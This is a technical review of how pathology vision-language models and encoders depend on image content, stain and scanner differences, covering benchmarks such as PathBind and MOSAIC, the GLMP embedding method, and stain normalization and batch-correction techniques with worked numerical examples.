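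Accuracy can also hold steady because some questions depend only on coarse structure, such as the arrangement of glands, which survives a lot of blur. Swapping in a different image helps to distinguish this from answering from the text. If a model keeps its answer under blur, it was probably using coarse structure if the swap changes that answer, and probably relying on the text if it doesn't. Patho-R1 lost 18.5 to 19.5 points with the wrong image, so it clearly uses the image for some questions. Quilt-LLaVA lost only 7 to 8 points, though its accuracy was lower to begin with.

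None of this shows whether a model noticed that something was wrong. The models were instructed to choose the best option and put only its letter in the answer field. Models that reason before answering were also instructed to describe the cells and tissue they could see. An assistant that followed these instructions could not reject a blank image.

Qwen2-VL scored 9.0% with blank images, the lowest score in the table. A model that always picked an option at random would score about 23%, so Qwen2-VL must have done something else. It may often have declined to choose, which is the most sensible response to a blank image but would count as a wrong answer.

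### Does pathology training make a model look less?

Zhang and colleagues argue that pathology training can raise a model's accuracy without making it use the image more, an effect they call the "domain training illusion". Their main example is Patho-R1. On the small PathMMU test, it was 11.5 points more accurate than its base model, Qwen2.5-VL, when both models had the images, and 17.3 points more accurate when neither did. Its multimodal gain, the accuracy added by the images, was therefore 15.3 points, compared with 21.1 for the base model.

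Patho-R1 clearly learned a lot from its pathology training that it can use without an image. It's less clear whether this makes the model rely less on images.

A model that answers more questions correctly from text alone has fewer left for the image to help with. Without images, Patho-R1 got 52.2% of the questions wrong and Qwen2.5-VL got 69.5% wrong. Adding images raised accuracy by 15.3 and 21.1 points respectively, a similar share of each model's text-only errors (29% and 30%).

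The gap is also much smaller than 5.8 points on other questions. Patho-R1's gain was 0.6 points higher than its base model's on PathMMU's full test set, 1.0 point lower on average across the public question sets, and 0.6 points lower on PathBind.

The comparison reverses when the right image is replaced with one from another part of the test set instead of being removed. This replacement lowered Patho-R1's score by 19.5 points and Qwen2.5-VL's by 17.4.

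The other pairs of models don't show a consistent pattern either. On PathBind, the gain was higher than the base model's for PathGen-LLaVA (by 4.1 points) and HuatuoGPT-Vision (by 2.9 points), but lower for Quilt-LLaVA (by 1.3 points). Pathology training seems to improve answers reliably but to have mixed effects on the use of images.

Zhang and colleagues also examined attention, the weights that determine how much each image patch influences the processing of a word. They gave each model the name of a feature that experts had outlined, took the 20% of the image that received the most attention, and calculated its overlap with the outline (the shared area divided by the combined area). On an existing public test, the overlap was 18.6% for Qwen2.5-VL and 14.9% for Patho-R1. In every model they examined, attention was spread over nearly the whole image and often changed little when they asked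 about a different feature. Attention is only a rough guide to what determines an answer, but these results give no reason to expect that an assistant would focus on the sharp part of a partly blurred image.

### Removing questions that need no image

To build PathBind, Zhang and colleagues tried to remove questions that a model can answer from the text:

1. They collected 13,139 questions from five public sets and removed invalid and duplicate ones.
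2. They gave the questions to GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro without images and removed every question that both answered correctly. This left 8,590.
3. They gave those to five more language models, again without images, and removed every question that at least three answered correctly. This left 6,356.
4. Two pathologists reviewed the rest, with a senior colleague settling disagreements. They removed near-duplicates, vague questions and images with the answer printed on them, then chose the best 1,500.

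They added 600 questions about images from a private teaching atlas, which GPT-5.4 drafted and pathologists checked.

The filtering partly worked. PathGen-LLaVA's multimodal gain rose from 9.8 points on the public sets to 16.9 on PathBind, and HuatuoGPT-Vision's rose from 9.8 to 18.0. But without images, Gemini-3-Pro still scored 54.2% and GPT-5.4 scored 50.0%, compared with 25% for guessing.

Those scores are higher than the filter should allow. Step 2 removed every question that both models answered correctly without the image, so their text-only accuracies on the 1,500 filtered questions should add up to at most 100%. The published accuracies average 55.1% and 49.8%, which adds up to about 105%. So on at least 4.9% of the questions, both models must have answered correctly in the final test after at least one of them had answered incorrectly during filtering. Perhaps their answers vary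 from run to run, or the reviewers edited some of the questions. Either way, a single pass through two models doesn't reliably identify questions that need the image.

The results of an image-quality test should therefore include text-only accuracy, even if the questions have been through a filter like this one.

### Newer models use the image more

*CaseScope* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested four general models newer than GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Pro, including Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-5.6-sol, along with 28 open models. One of its tasks comes close to testing what a model can see. Each item shows several images of a lesion and four statements about its structure or cells, two true and two false, so guessing would score 50%.

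| Model | Statements judged correctly | Change from adding the images |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 93.2% | +10.2 points |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 87.1% | +15.4 points |
| Qwen3.5-9B (best open model) | 81.5% | +16.3 points |
| Median of the open models | 62.0% | +3.4 points |
| PathGen-LLaVA | 50.1% | −0.4 points |
| Quilt-LLaVA | 49.4% | +3.4 points |
| Patho-R1-7B | 36.1% | +8.5 points |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 judged 83.0% of the statements correctly without any image. The true statements in an item describe the same disease, and the false ones describe diseases that resemble it, so a model with enough medical knowledge can probably work out which statements belong together. Adding the images raised the score by 10.2 points out of a possible 17. The best models evidently use both medical knowledge and the images well. PathGen-LLaVA and Quilt-LLaVA did no better than guessing, although both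 had to view all the images combined into one mosaic, which doesn't suit them. Patho-R1 scored below chance, probably because many of its replies didn't follow the required format, so its gain from the images is hard to interpret.

The CaseScope team didn't blur or recolor any images. The newer models rely more on the image, so they could be more sensitive to blur than PathGen-LLaVA. That would be an improvement if they also warned the user that the image was degraded.

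### Stated confidence

An assistant can express doubt without refusing to answer by rating its confidence as a number. That number is useful only if it tends to be higher when the answer is right. Sinhal, Sinhal and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Diagnosing Verbalized Confidence in a Medical Vision-Language Model for Selective Prediction*, using MedGemma, an open medical model from Google, and Gemma-3, the general model it is based on. They asked both models to sort 10,004 tiles from colorectal slides into nine classes, such as tumor, muscle, fat and empty background, and to state a confidence from 0 to 100.

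MedGemma was right on 40.6% of the tiles and Gemma-3 on 35.5%. MedGemma gave the same confidence, 95, for about 96% of the tiles, and its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones no better than chance (AUC 0.499). Gemma-3 used nine different confidence values and did modestly better than chance (AUC 0.698).

When Sinhal and colleagues told MedGemma to lower its confidence in ambiguous cases, its average confidence barely changed, from 95.18 to 95.11. A more extensively rewritten prompt with step-by-step instructions produced somewhat informative confidence scores (an AUC of 0.612), but accuracy under that prompt was only 27.4%. Whether the scores are informative therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model, and choosing a prompt for its accuracy doesn't guarantee useful scores.

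A few of their checks come close to a test of image quality:

- Given a plain gray image, MedGemma answered "background" with a confidence of 100. This is a defensible answer, because background was one of the nine classes.
- Given tiles whose pixels they had shuffled at random, which keeps the colors and destroys the tissue, it also answered "background" for 98% of them.
- Given no image at all, it named a tissue anyway. Under four of five prompts it answered normal colon lining, and under the fifth it answered cancer.

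MedGemma can recognize that an image contains no tissue, at least when the list of answers includes a suitable option. When no option fitted, it didn't point out that the image was missing. The study didn't test the case that matters most in practice, which is blur, where tissue is visible but its details are not.

Unlike PathMMU, this task used the same question for every tile, so the text gave no clue to the answer. MedGemma was right on 40.6% of the tiles. Always answering "normal colon lining" would be right on 8.8%, so MedGemma's multimodal gain was about 32 points. When Sinhal and colleagues swapped images between tiles, 98.6% of MedGemma's answers followed the image. Its accuracy is far lower than PathGen-LLaVA's 62.6% on PathMMU, but almost all of it comes from the image. A fixed question like this is better for measuring the effects of blur or staining.

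Disagreement between answers was a better warning of errors than the model's stated confidence. Sinhal and colleagues used five different prompts for each tile. They estimate that all five answers would agree on 10.8% of tiles, and that the shared answer would be right for 78.1% of those. On the 13.4% of tiles with the most disagreement, they estimate that the most common answer would be right only 17.6% of the time. But most of this benefit came from the one thoroughly rewritten prompt, and the method takes five queries per tile. Nobody has shown that blur increases the disagreement, though this would be easy to check.

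### Can assistants recognize a poor image when asked?

*Can MLLMs Perceive and Describe Medical Image Quality Beyond Scores?* (2025) covers medical images more generally, testing whether models can describe the quality of an image and compare two images. Medical models did worse than general ones, mainly because they were poor at perceiving basic visual faults and at judging quality reliably. This fits their training. The questions are usually about the disease, so the models get little practice in saying that an image is out of focus.

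*MedQ-Deg* (2026) reports that multimodal models show a systematic "metacognitive failure" when given degraded medical images, meaning roughly that they judge their own reliability badly. But the faults it describes include patient movement, noise from low-dose scans and uneven lighting in endoscopy, which have little in common with a tissue fold or a thick section. These results make it less likely that pathology assistants give good warnings about degraded images, but they don't replace a test on slides.

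A test of whether pathology assistants notice degraded images could copy the design of *Beyond the Evidence Boundary* (2026). It blurs medical images, or adds noise to them, in 14 steps that end in a completely black image. The prompt, which includes an instruction to abstain, stays the same throughout. This design lets researchers compare when accuracy drops with when the model starts to abstain. An assistant that notices the damage should start to abstain before its accuracy falls to the level it reaches from the text alone.

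### No direct test of stain or scanner

Testing whether an assistant's answers depend on the laboratory would require showing it the same tissue with different stains or from different scanners and checking whether the answers change. No such test appears to have been published for PathChat, SlideChat, Quilt-LLaVA or the newer assistants. *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity* (2026) is related, but it covers how language models judge the similarity of tissue images rather than how they answer diagnostic questions.

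Sinhal and colleagues come closest to testing this with a second set of 7,180 tiles from other patients, collected at a different time and in different staining and scanning batches. MedGemma's accuracy fell by 5.4 points, from 40.6% to 35.2%, and Gemma-3's by 4.5 points. MedGemma still stated almost the same confidence for nearly every tile. We can't attribute the drop to staining or scanning, because the mix of tissue also changed, with fat rising from 10.4% to 18.6% of the tiles, and the vision-language encoder PLIP became more accurate on the second set (53.8%, up from 49.7%). Both sets had also been through Macenko stain normalization before release, which would have removed some of the color difference.

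The audit of whole-slide benchmarks by Zhang and colleagues, a different group from the PathBind team, tested whether an actual assistant, WSI-LLaVA, does better on questions about patients whose slides were in its training data. It scored 3 to 8 points higher on those patients than on unseen ones, but the groups of unseen patients were small. On microscopy questions, it scored 71.8% on 78 items about seen patients and 64.3% on 14 items about unseen patients, a difference that could easily be chance. Even if the gap is real, it shows that the assistant memorized patients, not that it depends on their hospital's stain.

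The evidence that site signatures affect assistants' answers is therefore still indirect, because it comes from encoders and the classifiers built on them. It is reasonable to expect that some assistants also use the hospital as a shortcut, but the size of the effect is unknown. An assistant that takes most of its answers from the text could even be less affected than a classifier, because it makes little use of the image.

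Ryu and colleagues made aligned scans of tissue regions on five machines. For a direct test, a researcher could ask an assistant the same question about all five versions of each region and count how often the answer changes. Each image is 1,024 pixels wide and covers 800 µm, or about 0.78 µm per pixel, so the images would suit questions about tissue structure better than those about the fine texture of nuclei. An assistant that accepts 336-pixel images should get a crop about 260 µm wide, because shrinking the whole region would discard detail and could hide differences between scanners.

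Such a test would need a control, like the two identical scanners in Thiringer and colleagues' experiment, because assistants' answers can change even when the image doesn't. Sinhal and colleagues sent MedGemma the same 1,800 tiles with the same prompt in two sessions, and 54 of its answers changed. Reordering the answer options has a much larger effect. In CaseScope's ten-option diagnosis task, the best open model was right 50.6% of the time on average, but it chose the right diagnosis in all ten arrangements of the options only 17.9% of the time. For the best proprietary model, the figures were 78.3% and 61.7%. If an assistant changed 5% of its answers after a rescan, that would be little evidence that the new scan mattered unless far fewer answers changed when the assistant was given the original scan twice.

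## Do general language models match tissue across hospitals better than pathology encoders?

In September 2026, Yishu Zhang, Yun Li and Daiwei Zhang of the University of North Carolina published MOSAIC, a benchmark that compares language models with pathology encoders on tissue from different hospitals. Their paper, *Multimodal LLMs Outperform Pathology Foundation Models in Cross-Domain Histological Similarity*, covers five pathology encoders, six general-purpose encoders and six general multimodal language models. The best language models clearly beat the best pathology encoders on two of the three data sets that cross hospitals. But the language models had advantages that the encoders lacked, so the result is weaker evidence against the encoders than the paper's title implies.

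### Three tiles and one choice

Each comparison in MOSAIC has a reference tile and two candidates. One candidate shows the same tissue class from another hospital, and the other shows a different class from the reference's own hospital. The model must pick the candidate more similar to the reference, and the right answer is always the one with the same tissue class. The candidates come in random order, so guessing scores 50%.

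To test an encoder, software embeds the three tiles and picks the candidate with the smaller Euclidean (straight-line) distance to the reference. Suppose the reference is a tumor tile from hospital A. If the encoder places a tumor tile from hospital B 7 units away and a normal tile from hospital A 5 units away, the software wrongly picks the normal tile. With a second encoder that places them 4 and 6 units away, it would correctly pick the tumor tile. A language model instead gets the three images and a written instruction that is the same every time, so it can't work out the answer from the text, as assistants often can with ordinary question sets.

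The wrong candidate always comes from the same hospital as the reference, so an encoder that sorted tiles purely by hospital would score 0%, while one that represented nothing useful would score about 50%. A score far below 50% therefore suggests that an encoder gives the hospital more weight than the tissue. A model that can tell apart neither tissues nor hospitals would score higher than such an encoder, even if the encoder recognizes both.

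MOSAIC has 8,400 comparisons that cross hospitals or slides. Those from CAMELYON16 (lymph nodes), TCGA (squamous cell lung cancer) and BEETLE (breast cancer) cross hospitals. Those from HER2ST and TIGER (both breast) and CCTGS (colorectal) cross only slides, and their wrong candidate comes from the reference's own slide.

### Results across hospitals and slides

The table shows the percentage of correct choices for some of the models.

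| Model | CAMELYON16 | TCGA | BEETLE | HER2ST | CCTGS | TIGER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Pathology encoders* | | | | | | |
| Midnight | 64 | 36 | 48 | 46 | 72 | 20 |
| Virchow2 | 63 | 44 | 57 | 46 | 71 | 23 |
| CONCHv1.5 | 57 | 37 | 47 | 45 | 56 | 21 |
| H-optimus-0 | 40 | 18 | 45 | 44 | 55 | 22 |
| *General encoders* | | | | | | |
| Gemini Embedding 2 | 61 | 50 | 56 | 48 | 67 | 36 |
| DINOv2 | 52 | 44 | 51 | 55 | 60 | 36 |
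| *Language models* | | | | | | |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 73 | 56 | 58 | 53 | 72 | 37 |
| Qwen3.5 | 68 | 59 | 57 | 55 | 74 | 40 |
| GPT-5 Nano | 59 | 52 | 57 | 57 | 64 | 46 |

On CAMELYON16, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 73.0% and the best pathology encoder, Midnight, scored 64.0%. On TCGA, Qwen3.5 scored 58.9% and the best encoder, Virchow2, scored 44.0%. H-optimus-0 scored 17.7%, so it chose the tile from the reference's own hospital about 82% of the time. On BEETLE, the best models of each kind nearly tied, and on TIGER, every model did worse than guessing.

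The MOSAIC paper's claim that language models "consistently outperform" the pathology encoders holds on TCGA, HER2ST and TIGER, where every language model beat every pathology encoder. On both CAMELYON16 and CCTGS, the pathology encoder Midnight beat the same three of the six language models.

The results on HER2ST and TIGER are also weaker evidence than they look. GPT-5 Nano scored highest on both, but when all three tiles came from the same HER2ST slide, so that differences between slides couldn't interfere, it scored 61.6%, the lowest of all 17 models. Virchow2 scored highest on that test, at 73.5%, and the best language model, Gemini 3 Flash, scored 70.6%. GPT-5 Nano may therefore do well across slides partly because it is less sensitive to image differences in general, including those between slides. DINOv2, the encoder trained on ordinary photographs, has no language model and was not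 significantly worse than GPT-5 Nano across HER2ST slides.

The CAMELYON16 results are more convincing. With all three tiles from one hospital, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite scored 81.5% and Virchow2 scored 85.3%, so Gemini can clearly tell the tissues apart. Crossing to the other hospital lowered Gemini's score by 8.5 points and Virchow2's by almost 23. On BEETLE, however, the same change lowered Gemini's score by 26 points and Virchow2's by 34, so differences between hospitals evidently affect language models too.

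It's hard to say what a good score would be, because nobody gave the comparisons to pathologists. Even with all three tiles from one hospital, no model got above 72% on TCGA. One reason may be that "normal" covers everything outside the tumor, so two normal tiles can look nothing alike. Across hospitals, Qwen3.5 was right about 68% of the time when the reference tile was tumor and about 50% when it was normal.

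The margins are less certain than the number of comparisons suggests. The MOSAIC team tested for statistical significance only on HER2ST and CAMELYON16. It treated the comparisons as independent, but the 400 on CAMELYON16 come from 40 slides, so a few unusual slides could affect many of them. The team also dropped comparisons where a model gave no valid answer. Qwen3.5 had 46 of these on CAMELYON16, and counting them as guesses would lower its score from 68% to 66%.

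### Qwen3.5 against its own encoder

The MOSAIC team extracted Qwen3.5's vision encoder and scored it by distance, like the others. The encoder scored 0.41 on TCGA, and the full model scored 0.59. The full model scored higher on all six data sets, by 4 to 24 points.

If the extracted encoder works as it does inside Qwen3.5, its output must already contain enough information to match tissue across hospitals, but the distance calculation doesn't use it. Qwen3.5's advantage therefore seems to arise after the encoder, for at least two possible reasons. The language model can compare many patches of each tile, while the distance calculation uses one embedding per tile. The language model can also give some differences more weight than others instead of counting every difference between two embeddings, whether it comes from the tissue or the stain.

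Research on images outside pathology suggests that language models make good use of an encoder's output only some of the time. Takishita, Gala and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Can Compensate for Deficiencies in Visual Representations*, studied three models built on CLIP-type encoders. When they reduced how much the image patches could draw on one another, the language model largely made up for the loss. *Anchored, Not Graded* (2026) found the opposite in a task about the slant of textured surfaces. Linear probes could recover the geometry from the encoders, but the full models answered poorly.

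MOSAIC's other two pairs are less clear. Gemma 3 beat its encoder on TCGA, 0.53 to 0.39, but did slightly worse on CAMELYON16, 0.56 to 0.60. GLM-4.6V beat its encoder on every data set that crossed hospitals or slides, but that encoder's results look suspicious. When all three tiles came from one hospital, the encoder scored only 37% on CAMELYON16 and 32% on TCGA, even though differences between hospitals could not have lowered these scores. Something may have gone wrong when the team extracted its embeddings. The evidence that an advantage arises after the encoder therefore comes mostly from Qwen3.5.

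### Is the comparison fair to the encoders?

The language models were instructed to look at cell shape and tissue architecture, and to ignore stain intensity, imaging artifacts and differences in preparation. The encoders had no equivalent guidance. MOSAIC tested how much this mattered by asking two of the language models only which candidate was more similar.

| Model and data set | Full instruction | Plain prompt |
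|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, CAMELYON16 | 0.705 | 0.668 |
| GPT-5 Nano, CAMELYON16 | 0.590 | 0.555 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, HER2ST | 0.549 | 0.510 |
| GPT-5 Nano, HER2ST | 0.570 | 0.560 |

With the plain prompt, Gemini 3 Flash's lead over Midnight on CAMELYON16 shrank from 6.5 points to 2.8, or about 11 comparisons out of 400. More than half of the lead therefore came from the instruction that the plain prompt left out. The ability to follow such an instruction is a real advantage of language models, and a hospital could use it, but it doesn't show that they match tissue more robustly than pathology encoders without one.

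The closest equivalent for an encoder is a linear classifier trained on top, which can learn to ignore the hospital. In its earlier paper, described below, the University of North Carolina group trained linear classifiers on Virchow2's embeddings and tested them on hospitals not in the training data. The AUC for telling tumor from normal tissue was 0.993 on CAMELYON16 and 0.855 on TCGA. In MOSAIC, Virchow2 scored 0.63 and 0.44 on the same collections. The tasks differ, but a score of 0.5 is chance level in both, so Virchow2 encodes far more about the tissue than its MOSAIC scores suggest.

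In *fmMAP*, Nguyen and Ho (2026) reached a similar result without a language model. By the robustness index, hospital differences dominated the raw embeddings of all eight encoders they tested, and transforming those embeddings made all eight robust.

MOSAIC's conclusion therefore holds for uses that depend on raw distances, especially image search. A classifier built on the same encoders might still work.

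The MOSAIC team also argue that the encoders' training objective is probably to blame, because encoders trained on more slides did no better. Midnight, trained on 12,000 slides, roughly matched encoders trained on hundreds of thousands. That is fair evidence that adding slides isn't enough. But the five encoders also differ in size, data and training method, so comparing them can't show that the objective is the cause. The DINOv2 model trained on photographs beat UNI2-h, H-optimus-0 and Virchow2 on HER2ST and TIGER, although all three were trained with the DINOv2 method or a variant of it. CONCHv1.5 learned from captions, a different objective, and did no better than the other encoders.

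Changing the training objective may still help. *Contrastive fine-tuning against stain and scanner bias improves robustness and downstream performance* (2026) retrained encoders to match images of the same tissue across stains and scanners, and they became more robust. But this training requires matched images, so the effect of the new objective can't be separated from that of the new data.

### Why does CONCHv1.5 do badly here?

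CONCHv1.5 was among the most stable encoders when Thiringer and colleagues rescanned the same slides, yet it scored only 0.37 on TCGA in MOSAIC. Virchow2 had some of the weakest rescanning results but the best TCGA score of the five pathology encoders.

An encoder can pass the rescan test and fail the one in MOSAIC. After a rescan, it only has to place the new image closer to the old one than to other patients' slides. If changing scanners moves an image by 2 units and different patients' tumors lie about 6 units apart, the encoder passes easily. In MOSAIC, the matching tile comes from another patient, and another laboratory fixed, cut and stained it. If those differences put it 8 units from the reference, and normal tissue from the reference's own hospital is 7 units away, the same encoder fails.

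Resistance to scanner changes does not help with differences that arise before scanning. CONCHv1.5 had already struggled with such differences on soft-tissue tumors stained in many hospitals. It also had slightly more trouble with the TCGA tissue itself, scoring 63% when all three tiles came from one hospital. This was the lowest score of the five pathology encoders, though the others scored at most six points higher.

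### Turning tiles into text and back into numbers

A language model's choice between two tiles isn't an embedding, so it can't directly replace an encoder in search software or a classifier. *Mitigating Batch Effects in Histopathology via Language-Mediated Robust Embedding Generation* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, June 2026) addresses this with GLMP, a method that has a language model describe the tissue in words and then converts the words into an embedding. GLMP's eleven authors include all three MOSAIC authors, so the two papers are not independent support for the idea that language helps. MOSAIC doesn't cite or test GLMP.

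GLMP processes one slide at a time:

1. Software cuts the slide into squares 128 µm wide, and Virchow2 embeds each one.
2. A clustering program sorts the squares into ten groups of similar tissue and picks 25 typical squares from each.
3. Gemini 2.5 Pro receives all 250 images and describes each group under five headings, such as tissue architecture, cell appearance and inflammation. The prompt limits each heading to one or two sentences and forbids comments on artifacts unless they obscure the tissue.
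4. A text encoder turns each group's description into an embedding. The software repeats the description step ten times and averages the results.
5. Each square gets a weighted average of the ten group embeddings.

The weights depend on how similar the square's Virchow2 embedding is to the center of each group. With similarities cⱼ, the weight for group j is

pⱼ = exp(cⱼ / 0.1) / Σ exp(cₖ / 0.1)

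If there were only two groups, with similarities of 0.9 and 0.8, the first description would have a weight of e⁹/(e⁹ + e⁸) = 0.73 in the square's embedding, and the second would have 0.27.

The earlier paper *Histopathology Multi-modal Embedding for Pathology Composed Retrieval* (2025) uses public pathology images and captions to adapt a multimodal language model, and takes the embedding from inside it. This requires access to the model's internal values, which companies don't provide for models like Gemini, whereas GLMP needs only the text.

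### How well GLMP works

The table compares GLMP with three encoders. The first two rows show how accurately a linear probe identifies the hospital, so lower is better. The last two show the AUC for telling tumor from normal tissue at a hospital absent from the training data.

| Test | GLMP | Virchow2 | H-optimus-1 | CONCH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying the hospital, CAMELYON16 (chance 50%) | 62.1% | 99.98% | 99.99% | 99.9% |
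| Identifying the hospital, TCGA (chance 33%) | 47.5% | 96.0% | 97.9% | 72.2% |
| Tumor or normal, CAMELYON16 | 0.971 | 0.993 | 0.991 | 0.986 |
| Tumor or normal, TCGA | 0.891 | 0.855 | 0.881 | 0.799 |

GLMP removes most of the site signature, far more than stain normalization has removed in these tests. The benefit for diagnosis is smaller. On CAMELYON16, all seven pathology encoders did better than GLMP at the unseen hospital. On TCGA, GLMP did best, but it led H-optimus-1 by only 0.011. GLMP's result ranged from 0.861 to 0.897 depending on the clustering, so a different choice could have erased the lead.

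GLMP got its best results when the hospital predicted the diagnosis in the training data. Zhang, Wu and colleagues adapted Kömen and colleagues' most extreme test on CAMELYON16, in which hospital and cancer are perfectly linked in the training set and the link is reversed in the test set. The encoders' AUCs fell to nearly zero without stain normalization, while GLMP's stayed nearly perfect. On TCGA, every method got much worse, and only GLMP stayed above 0.5.

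The CAMELYON16 version of the test may overstate GLMP's performance. GLMP's embedding for a square mixes in descriptions of other tissue on the slide, whereas an encoder's embedding uses only the square. Every tumor square in this test came from a slide with a metastasis and every normal square from a slide without one, so any hint of cancer on the slide would reveal the square's label.

Zhang, Wu and colleagues credit the prompt with filtering out the hospital signature. When they asked Gemini to describe stain color, focus and other technical features as well, the probe's accuracy on CAMELYON16 rose from 62% to 73%, so the prompt does matter. But 73% is still far below the encoders' 99.9% or more, even though the text now included the stain. Most of the signature apparently disappears because ten short descriptions can't carry it, regardless of the prompt.

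Accuracy depends heavily on the choice of language model. On CAMELYON16, tumor classification was 91% accurate with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74% with the weaker Gemini 2.0 Flash. When asked directly whether a single square showed tumor, Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 70% of the time, compared with 86% when it judged whole groups of squares. It needs many examples of the same tissue to describe it well.

### What a description leaves out

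GLMP represents every square on a slide with the same ten descriptions and varies only their weights. This removes hospital signal, but it also removes tissue detail. Two squares with the same weights get the same embedding, even if their nuclei look different. The weights come from Virchow2, so GLMP still depends entirely on a pathology encoder to distinguish squares within a group. The weights may also reintroduce some hospital signal, because a shift that is the same for every square on a slide can change the similarities that determine the weights, even though it doesn't affect the clustering.

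The descriptions may also be wrong. Zhang, Wu and colleagues judged them only by how well the final embeddings performed, and didn't have pathologists check them.

Small findings are the most likely to be missed, because Gemini is prompted to describe what most of a group's images share and to omit minor or focal findings. A metastasis of a few cells could end up in a group of mostly normal squares and never appear in the text. The classification tests on CAMELYON16 would not reveal this, because they used only squares that lay entirely inside or entirely outside the annotated tumor, which excluded any metastasis too small to fill a square 128 µm wide.

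## Which methods make pathology models less sensitive to stain and scanner?

Software can mask a fold or a blurred patch, but a different stain or scanner affects the whole slide, so any correction has to work without removing tissue. Researchers have tried correcting the image, the encoder, the embeddings it produces, and the model that makes the slide-level prediction. Briefly retraining the encoder has produced the largest recent gains in robustness scores. The best evidence for more consistent patient predictions comes from training the slide-level model on slides scanned several times. Several of these methods can remove information about disease along with the differences between hospitals.

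### Recoloring the image

Stain normalization is the oldest approach. The Reinhard method adjusts every pixel in an image so that the mean and standard deviation of each color channel match those of a reference image.

New value = (old value − image mean) × (reference spread / image spread) + reference mean

Matching the mean and spread of one image's colors to another's treats a difference in average color as a difference in stain, when the images may just contain different tissue. Suppose two images have exactly the same stain, with nuclei at a brightness of 80 and everything else at 200. Nuclei cover 60% of the first image, which is mostly tumor, and 20% of the second. The means are 128 and 176, and the standard deviations are 59 and 48. Normalizing the first image to the second raises the brightness of its nuclei from 80 to 137, while the nuclei in the second image stay at 80.

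The Macenko method works with the dyes instead:

1. Convert each pixel to optical density.
2. Estimate the image's two dye colors and the amount of each dye in every pixel.
3. Scale the amounts so that the image's near-maximum, usually the 99th percentile, equals the reference's.
4. Recombine the scaled amounts using the reference's dye colors.

If the near-maximum for hematoxylin is 1.2 in the image and 1.0 in the reference, a pixel with 0.60 units ends up with 0.50. The result depends less on how much of the image nuclei cover than it does in the Reinhard method. But nuclei that are dark because of the disease, as in many cancers, also become lighter.

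Normalization needs no training and works with any model, including one whose internals are not public. But it changes only color, so much of the hospital signature remains, as Howard et al. and Kömen et al. found.

### Varying the colors during training

Stain augmentation varies the training images and leaves the user's images unchanged. Software randomly changes the amount of each dye in a training tile (say, 10% more hematoxylin and 10% less eosin). Training that rewards the network for giving the same output before and after the change penalizes sensitivity to stain.

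In *HERO*, Li, Amidi and colleagues (2026) describe an encoder trained this way at the company Caris Life Sciences. They took small crops from each tile, varied the hematoxylin, eosin and remaining color separately, and also applied ordinary color changes, blur and grayscale conversion. The network learned to produce matching outputs for crops of the same tile. It has about 1.1 billion parameters and was trained on 500 million tiles from roughly 575,000 slides.

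HERO's robustness index averages 0.892 over three PathoROB data sets, compared with 0.861 for Virchow2, which was trained on 3.1 million slides. HERO also led on PLISM, the collection of tissue stained and scanned in many ways. A tile's counterpart was among HERO's ten closest candidates 79% of the time after a change of scanner, 42% after a change of stain and 28% after both. The figures for H-optimus-0, the next best encoder overall, were 74%, 33% and 17%. Stain remains the harder problem, although a perfect score may be impossible because restained tiles come from neighboring sections with slightly different cells.

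We can't attribute these results to the varied colors, because Li and colleagues also limited how often common tissue patterns appeared in training and added a final stage to preserve fine detail. They measured only the final stage's effect separately. It raised the robustness index from 0.881 to 0.892 and slightly worsened predictions of gene activity. They trained the encoder on Caris's own slides, so the public test collections were probably not in its training data.

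At slide level, HERO averaged 0.673 over 39 clinical tasks, just ahead of UNI2 at 0.665, and scored best on 15 of them. Its lead came from predicting mutations, treatment response and survival. These figures measure accuracy, not robustness, because the models for each task were trained and tested on patients from the same collection. Li and colleagues acknowledge that slide-level robustness across institutions has yet to be measured. HERO also ranked seventh of eight encoders on calibration, though the differences were small.

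Augmentation teaches a network to ignore only the changes that the software can imitate. Randomly varying the simulated dye amounts doesn't reproduce the effects of a scanner's optics or a thick section. An alternative is to train on slides whose staining actually varies. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation* found that models were more robust when their training data included a small number of these slides.

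### Correcting finished embeddings

Batch correction adjusts embeddings after the encoder has produced them. *Sources of Batch Effects in Histopathology* lists several methods, including ComBat and Harmony, that biologists use to combine gene activity measurements from different laboratories. These methods take a table of numbers as input, so they suit a set of embeddings but not raw images.

ComBat adjusts embeddings in roughly the way Reinhard adjusts colors. For each number in the embedding, it estimates how much a site's average and spread differ from the rest, then removes the difference. When a site has few samples, it relies less on that site's own estimates.

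Kömen, de Jong and colleagues (2025) tested corrections of this kind together with stain normalization in the preprint that introduced PathoROB, *Towards Robust Foundation Models for Digital Pathology*. The corrections considerably reduced the risk of serious diagnostic errors but did not eliminate it. Choosing a more robust encoder also helped.

Nguyen and Ho's method, fmMAP, also transforms embeddings after the model has produced them. They report that it made site prediction less accurate and raised average tissue classification accuracy to more than 96%. Correction evidently doesn't have to reduce tissue accuracy, at least on the public collections they used.

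The software can't compute an average for a new hospital until the hospital has supplied some slides. If those first slides come mostly from cancer patients, the software will treat part of the cancer's appearance as characteristic of the hospital.

### How a correction can remove the disease

Suppose one number in an embedding is 2 for tumor and 0 for normal tissue, and hospital B's scanner adds 10 to it. Tumor makes up 80% of hospital A's tiles and 20% of hospital B's. The hospitals' averages are therefore 1.6 and 10.4, and subtracting them gives these values:

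| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Tumor | 0.4 | 1.6 |
| Normal | −1.6 | −0.4 |

The scanner's shift of 10 is gone, but a tumor tile from A is now only 0.8 above a normal tile from B, although the true difference between tumor and normal tissue is 2. Real embeddings vary from tile to tile, so a smaller gap means more errors.

If a share p of A's tiles and a smaller share q of B's tiles show tumor, the gap that remains is

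Gap = 2 × (1 − (p − q))

The gap stays at 2 when both hospitals have the same share of tumor tiles. It shrinks to zero when all of A's tiles show tumor and all of B's are normal, because the correction then removes the entire difference between tumor and normal tissue. In that case, no method can separate the effect of the hospital from the effect of the disease using only their labels, since either effect could explain any difference between the two groups.

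Milder cases are easier to correct. Researchers can balance the data before they estimate the correction, or give ComBat the diagnoses so that it preserves the differences linked to them. But ComBat can't use the diagnosis for a new patient's slide, because that is what the model is meant to predict.

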